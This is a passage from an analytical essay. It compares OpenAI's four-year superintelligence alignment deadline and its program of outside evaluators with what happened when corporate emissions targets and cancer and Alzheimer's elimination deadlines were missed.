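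On 12 September Altman pledged "employee level" access for outside evaluators, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that OpenAI's pilot appeared much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, was happy with the choice of groups and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them. But he thought the programme fell short of Altman's pledge, which OpenAI's announcement didn't mention. OpenAI said it was meeting different commitments, made under the White House Accord, and he found that plausible. He hoped the pilot would lead to the fuller access Altman had promised.

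Outside review can therefore slip much as a deadline can, so it may need dates of its own. Anthropic has set a target date of 15 December 2026 for publishing a proposal on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including who should pay them and how to protect their independence.

If Apollo and Transluce started their work at OpenAI in mid-November, Apollo will finish by about mid-March 2027 and Transluce by about the end of December 2026. Unless OpenAI extends their work, both will finish well before 5 July 2027, the deadline for OpenAI's four-year goal of solving superintelligence alignment. Neither is responsible for judging whether OpenAI is on course to meet that goal.

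## What missed deadlines have cost in other fields

OpenAI has until July 2027 to meet its four-year goal, so nobody can yet say what consequences the company would face for missing it. Many public deadlines in other fields have already passed. Corporate emissions targets provide the best data, because more than a thousand companies had one that ended in 2020. Goals for ending a disease resemble alignment in another way, because the people who set them didn't know how to reach them.

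### Emissions targets that ended in 2020

Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, studied 1,041 companies that had reported a 2020 target to CDP, an organisation that collects companies' climate data. They included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's direct emissions or of the emissions from the energy it bought. They checked what each company reported after 2020 ended, and counted an unmet target as having disappeared if the company had stopped reporting on it before then. They excluded companies that had stopped reporting to CDP altogether.

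| What happened to the target | Companies | Share | Companies whose result made the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 | 60.8% | 48 |
| Failed | 88 | 8.5% | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% | 0 |

Companies were more than three times as likely to drop a target as to report missing one. Some companies that dropped targets had probably moved on to more ambitious ones with later dates. But 63.2% would have missed the target they dropped, among those whose results Jiang and colleagues could calculate from the company's own emissions figures. The pandemic explains little of this, because only 15% of the targets were dropped in 2020.

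A company can also drop a target and replace it with later ones. Finnair's 2020 target was missing from its financial statements when 2020 arrived, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). By then the airline had two new targets, for 2025 and 2045.

Of the 88 companies that failed, only 26 acknowledged it in their sustainability reports, and 16 of those used plain words such as "failed" or "missed". None of the 88 issued a press release, while twelve successful companies did, and journalists covered all twelve. Three of the failures made the news, all at companies that had admitted them.

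Jiang and colleagues found no significant reaction from investors to missed targets, and no significant change in media sentiment or in shareholders' environmental proposals. Environmental ratings mostly didn't change either, although one agency gave lower scores to companies that had missed an easy target. Ratings and media sentiment had improved when companies first announced their targets, so a company could gain from announcing a target and lose very little by missing it.

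These figures are based on companies' own reports, and companies with 2020 targets had better environmental records than others that reported to CDP, so actual results across all companies may be worse. Still, 61% of the companies met their targets even though missing them would have had few consequences, so many must have had other reasons to try.

Requiring companies to disclose more doesn't obviously help. In countries with mandatory environmental disclosure, 34% of companies dropped their targets, compared with 22% elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may find dropping a target less damaging than missing it, or that the successes reported elsewhere may be less reliable. Press attention looks more useful. Companies whose emissions got more coverage met their targets more often and dropped them less often, though this is only a correlation.

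### The expected cost of a lapse

A company that is thinking of letting a target lapse could estimate what it stands to lose:

expected cost = chance that people notice × cost if they notice

Audience-cost theory is mostly about how much a failure costs once it is publicized, but the chance that it will be publicized matters just as much. The emissions study gives a rough figure for each. Journalists covered 3 of the 88 failures, or 3.4%. Headlines mentioned the failures of two companies, Kraft Heinz and FedEx. From the day before the article to ten trading days after it, their shares fell short of expected returns by 5.8% and 4.2%, an average of about 5%. The expected cost of a failure is therefore 3.4% of 5%, or 0.17% of the company's value. A company worth $10 billion would expect to lose $17 million, although it would lose $500 million if the failure made the news.

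Two companies are far too few for a reliable average, and other news may have moved their shares. The 5% figure is probably too high, because Jiang and colleagues found no significant reaction to the news coverage over three days. Both companies also faced environmental proposals from shareholders the following year.

The same calculation gives companies a reason to keep quiet. Of the 26 companies that admitted failing, 3 (about 11.5%) made the news, so admitting failure would have an expected cost of about $58 million for the $10 billion company. None of the 62 that failed without admitting it made the news, so on these figures keeping quiet had no expected cost. Jiang and colleagues worry that the public may end up punishing the most honest companies.

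Admitting failure can help others. FedEx explained that there wasn't enough sustainable aviation fuel, and other articles then covered the shortage. Leike's promised account of why alignment research had fallen short could help other researchers in the same way. Unfortunately, the incentives discourage giving such an account.

Jiang and colleagues suggest announcing results on fixed days, as companies already do with earnings, so that journalists know when to look. If journalists covered half of all failures and coverage cost a company as much as it does now, the $10 billion company's expected cost would rise from $17 million to $250 million.

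The four-year goal already has such a day. Forecasters have a question about it and journalists have marked its anniversary, so somebody will almost certainly notice if OpenAI says nothing in July 2027. OpenAI's expected loss therefore depends mainly on how serious the consequences would be once people noticed, and there is no good estimate of that. Companies that miss earnings targets can suffer falling share prices, smaller bonuses and dismissals. But weak earnings cost investors money directly, while late alignment research may cost them nothing until a system goes wrong.

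### Three deadlines for ending a disease

In early 2003 Andrew von Eschenbach, director of the US National Cancer Institute (NCI), gave the institute the goal of eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015. In the NCI's *Eliminating Suffering and Death from Cancer by 2015* (2003), he argued that researchers now understood enough about how cancer develops to interrupt the process, even if they couldn't cure the disease. He called the date a challenge and "not a promise".

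In September 2010 the National Breast Cancer Coalition, a network of US advocacy groups, launched a campaign to end breast cancer by 1 January 2020. It explained why in its *Deadline 2020 White Paper* (2020). Research funding and access to care had improved, but the coalition had decided that "more of the same" wouldn't end the disease. It wanted researchers to coordinate their work and answer for the results. It also thought that organisations avoid bold deadlines because they fear failure. When people asked what would happen if it failed, the coalition answered that it had already failed the millions who had died.

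In May 2012, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a national plan whose first goal was to prevent and effectively treat Alzheimer's disease by 2025. A 2011 law required HHS to have a plan and update it every year, with help from an advisory council.

Scientists objected to the two cancer deadlines. Von Eschenbach recalled that the Nobel laureate David Baltimore had called his goal dangerous and irresponsible because it raised people's expectations. In November 2012, a Nature editorial quoted in *Hope is not a good strategy, in life or in disease research* (2012) called the breast cancer deadline misguided and said the coalition was putting public trust at risk by promising something science couldn't yet deliver. Stephen Johnston, a researcher at Arizona State University, defended the campaign in a letter to Nature that he shared with the American Council on Science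 and Health, saying the campaign came from frustration with slow progress. The coalition replied that the lack of progress, after billions of dollars of public money, had damaged trust more than any deadline could.

The wording of all three goals shifted over time. At the launch, Extra's *The National Breast Cancer Coalition* (2010) described a call "to end the disease" by 2020, and the coalition's president used similar words in HuffPost's *The End of Breast Cancer*. By 2014, Ford's *National Breast Cancer Coalition Set a Deadline for Breast Cancer* (2014) reported that the aim was to "know how to end" it, though the white paper says that had been the aim since 2010. Knowing how to end a disease is much easier than ending it, but it is closer to what OpenAI promised, since the four-year goal was also to find a method.

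HHS's latest account of its goal says "prevent or effectively treat" in one place, where the original says "and". That may be a slip, but an effective treatment alone would satisfy the new wording. After his deadline passed, von Eschenbach said he had meant to "control" cancer. He had never promised a cure, but he told a Senate hearing in 2005 that by 2015 nobody with cancer would suffer or die from it.

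### Attention and money

The evidence that a goal brought in money is strongest for the Alzheimer's goal. Research funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) rose almost ninefold, from $445 million in 2011 to $3.9 billion in 2026, according to the Alzheimer's Impact Movement (2026), a lobbying group. However, the figures since 2015 also include other dementias.

The date helped to organise the requests. NIH began giving Congress a yearly estimate of the extra money it needed to make progress on the disease, starting with $323 million for 2017. Francis Collins, then NIH's director, said the agency would update the estimate every year through 2025 because that was the plan's target date.

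The date accounts for at most part of the increase. Congress had passed the law requiring a plan more than a year before HHS chose 2025, advocacy groups lobbied for the money throughout, and the number of people with dementia was growing. Congress might have spent much of this money even if the plan had no date.

The breast cancer campaign got a lot of attention but had less success in Congress. Bill Clinton became its honorary chair, and more than 300,000 people signed a petition to the White House. The National Breast Cancer Coalition also drafted a bill to create a national commission on ending the disease. It won 274 sponsors in the House and 54 in the Senate, a majority of both, but the House leadership never allowed a vote. The coalition lists $3.75 billion for a defence research programme among its achievements. It had helped win that programme in the early 1990s, so the deadline can't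 explain why the programme existed, though the coalition's lobbying may have helped to keep it going.

Money became tighter at the NCI after von Eschenbach set his date. *Language With A Purpose* (Goldberg, 2006) reprints a 2005 exchange in which Senator Arlen Specter asked him what it would take to reach the goal by 2010 instead. Von Eschenbach said it would take about $600 million a year on top of a budget of $4.8 billion. Specter replied that this was "the kind of specificity we like to have".

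He should have been more suspicious. If one-eighth more money could halve the time left to end all cancer deaths, the original date can't have had much to do with a research schedule. The NCI didn't get an increase that large. The Cancer Letter, a newsletter, reported that the institute might need to cut up to $150 million, and by May 2006 Goldberg was describing its budgets as shrinking. The Alzheimer's goal was backed by a law and a persistent lobby, which probably did more for its funding than the date did.

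### Scientific progress

By the end of 2025, doctors had two approved drugs that target amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. Regulators also cleared two blood tests that year. These are advances, but the drugs only slow the disease, and only in people at an early stage. The *Summary of Meeting* (2026) of the Advisory Council on Alzheimer's Research, Care, and Services records that council member Jonathan Weiss asked why such large investments had done so little for patients.

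If the deadline contributed to these advances, it did so mostly by bringing in more funding. HHS says that NIH-funded research made the first blood test possible, and that NIH support helped more than two dozen drug candidates reach clinical trials. Some of that work presumably depended on the larger budget. But nobody can say which projects would have gone unfunded without the 2025 deadline, and drug companies had their own reasons to look for a treatment.

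There is a more direct case for crediting the breast cancer deadline with one research effort, the Artemis Project. As part of its campaign, the coalition brought scientists and advocates together in the project to work on a vaccine to prevent the disease and on ways to stop it from spreading through the body. In interviews, one participant said the deadline "forced all of us to get along", and others said it had made them more ambitious. This is decent evidence that a deadline can motivate people, though the coalition conducted the interviews and chose which ones to quote.

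In mid-2020 the vaccine was months away from its first safety trial in people, a stage that comes before anyone knows whether a vaccine prevents the disease. The National Breast Cancer Coalition was therefore far too generous in describing itself as "remarkably close" to its goal. The coalition expected 42,170 American women to die of breast cancer that year (*NBCC Launches Its 13 Minutes Campaign to Stop the Clock*, 2020).

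There is little sign that the NCI's date changed cancer research. Robert Cook-Deegan, a professor of public policy, wrote in The Cancer Letter's *The False Allure of The Cancer Cure* that the date affected von Eschenbach's credibility much more. He blamed poor communication and the contrast between revolutionary language and fairly ordinary policies. The NCI did plan some sensible projects under the goal, such as linking research databases and improving clinical trials. Cancer treatment also improved, but some of the drugs that changed it came from earlier work, such as Herceptin, a drug for one type of breast cancer that researchers developed in the 1980s and 1990s.

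Cook-Deegan was less critical of the breast cancer campaign because its leader was neither naive nor unrealistic. He wrote that "deadlines can be good as long as they are not vacuous."

### After the deadline

HHS admitted that it had not reached its goal. Its 2025 update, the *National Plan to Address Alzheimer's Disease* (2025), says that 2025 "has ended and Alzheimer's disease is not yet entirely preventable or treatable", then reports "significant progress". The word "entirely" softens the admission, but the plan does name the old deadline. A year earlier, it had looked less certain that HHS would do so. The Administration for Community Living's *HHS Releases 2024 Update to the National Plan To Address Alzheimer's Disease* (2024) listed the goal without its date, which the summary of the 2021 update had included.

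Nobody seems to have punished HHS for missing its deadline. Congress had already extended the law for another decade in October 2024, 15 months before the deadline passed. About five weeks after it passed, the Alzheimer's Association's *$100 Million Increase for Alzheimer's and Dementia Research Signed into Law* (2026) announced more money for research. In August the Alzheimer's Association (2026) sent HHS nine pages of suggestions for the next plan. It mentioned the 2025 goal but didn't say that HHS had missed it or ask for a new date.

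This leniency makes sense, because cutting Alzheimer's research for not having found a cure would hurt patients far more than officials. A funder who wants a problem solved often has no good way to penalise failure.

At the February 2026 council meeting, HHS officials said they wanted a new goal and a new approach for 2035, "rather than just change the year" of the deadline. In *Approach for Updating National Plan 2026-2035*, Lamont and Okafor proposed asking the public for ideas before publishing a new plan late in the year. HHS (2026) announced that plan on 22 October. Walters (2026), in *HHS Updates National Alzheimer Disease Plan to Prioritize Prevention*, describes its emphasis on reducing risk, detecting dementia early and developing treatments faster.

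The breast cancer coalition also acknowledged missing its deadline. About six months after the date, it published a white paper explaining why it had set a deadline and describing the bill's failure. The coalition was less willing to consider that the goal had been unrealistic, and blamed the recession and a lack of national leadership. It set no new date for ending the disease. In September 2020 it began a campaign with the slogan "Stop the Clock", a reference to a woman dying of breast cancer every 13 minutes.

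Von Eschenbach was no longer at the NCI when his deadline arrived. He became acting head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in September 2005. The following February he said that people were still struggling with whether the date should be 2014, 2015 or 2016. In 2006 the NCI published a strategic plan for reaching the goal, according to Oncology News International's *NCI Outlines Strategies to End Ca Death by 2015*. Goldberg reported that by May von Eschenbach had stopped mentioning the goal in his FDA speeches, and NCI officials were becoming reluctant to mention it.

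This looks a lot like what happened at OpenAI, except that the NCI had written a detailed plan. The plan didn't save the goal once its main supporter had left and many scientists thought the goal absurd. The Alzheimer's goal lasted longer, through several changes of government. One likely reason is that the law required a new plan every year, so someone had to decide each year what to write about the 2025 goal.

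Von Eschenbach did face consequences, but mostly for announcing the date rather than missing it. Scientists ridiculed him while he still ran the NCI, but the Senate confirmed him as head of the FDA. Big Think reports that Harold Varmus, who led the NCI some years later, said the goal had no basis in reality. In an interview a year after the deadline, *Andrew von Eschenbach and the Cancer Cure* (2016), von Eschenbach called his statement the biggest mistake of his life. He still thought the idea was right and blamed himself for explaining it badly.

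### Where the comparison with alignment fails

Each year of delay in medical research does roughly similar harm, because researchers aren't racing against an event that would make their work useless. If a way to prevent Alzheimer's is found in 2035, ten years late, the delay will have been terrible for the people who fell ill in the meantime, but the discovery will still help everyone who would have developed the disease after that. Being late with a method for aligning superintelligence might do no harm or might make the method almost worthless, depending on whether superintelligence arrived first. We can therefore learn something from disease deadlines about how organisations behave when they miss a date, but very little about how much damage a missed alignment deadline would do.

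HHS and the breast cancer coalition also weren't causing Alzheimer's or breast cancer, so they couldn't have reduced the danger by pausing their work. OpenAI is trying to build the kind of system that it needs to learn how to align, so it can respond to a missed deadline by slowing down. It also has a commercial reason to reassure people, which the coalition lacked. Leniency makes less sense for OpenAI than for HHS, because outsiders can demand a slowdown without taking money away from alignment research.

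Companies with emissions targets do cause the hazard, so their incentives are more like OpenAI's. But they mostly know how to reduce their emissions and can measure the result. No case here combines a company that creates the hazard with a scientific problem that nobody knows how to solve.

Success is also easier to recognise in medicine. HHS couldn't have claimed to have beaten Alzheimer's while more than seven million Americans were living with it, and the coalition would have had to account for tens of thousands of deaths a year. HHS's honesty about 2025 is encouraging, but it had little choice. Alignment researchers can't safely test a superintelligence the way doctors try a treatment on volunteers and count how many get better.
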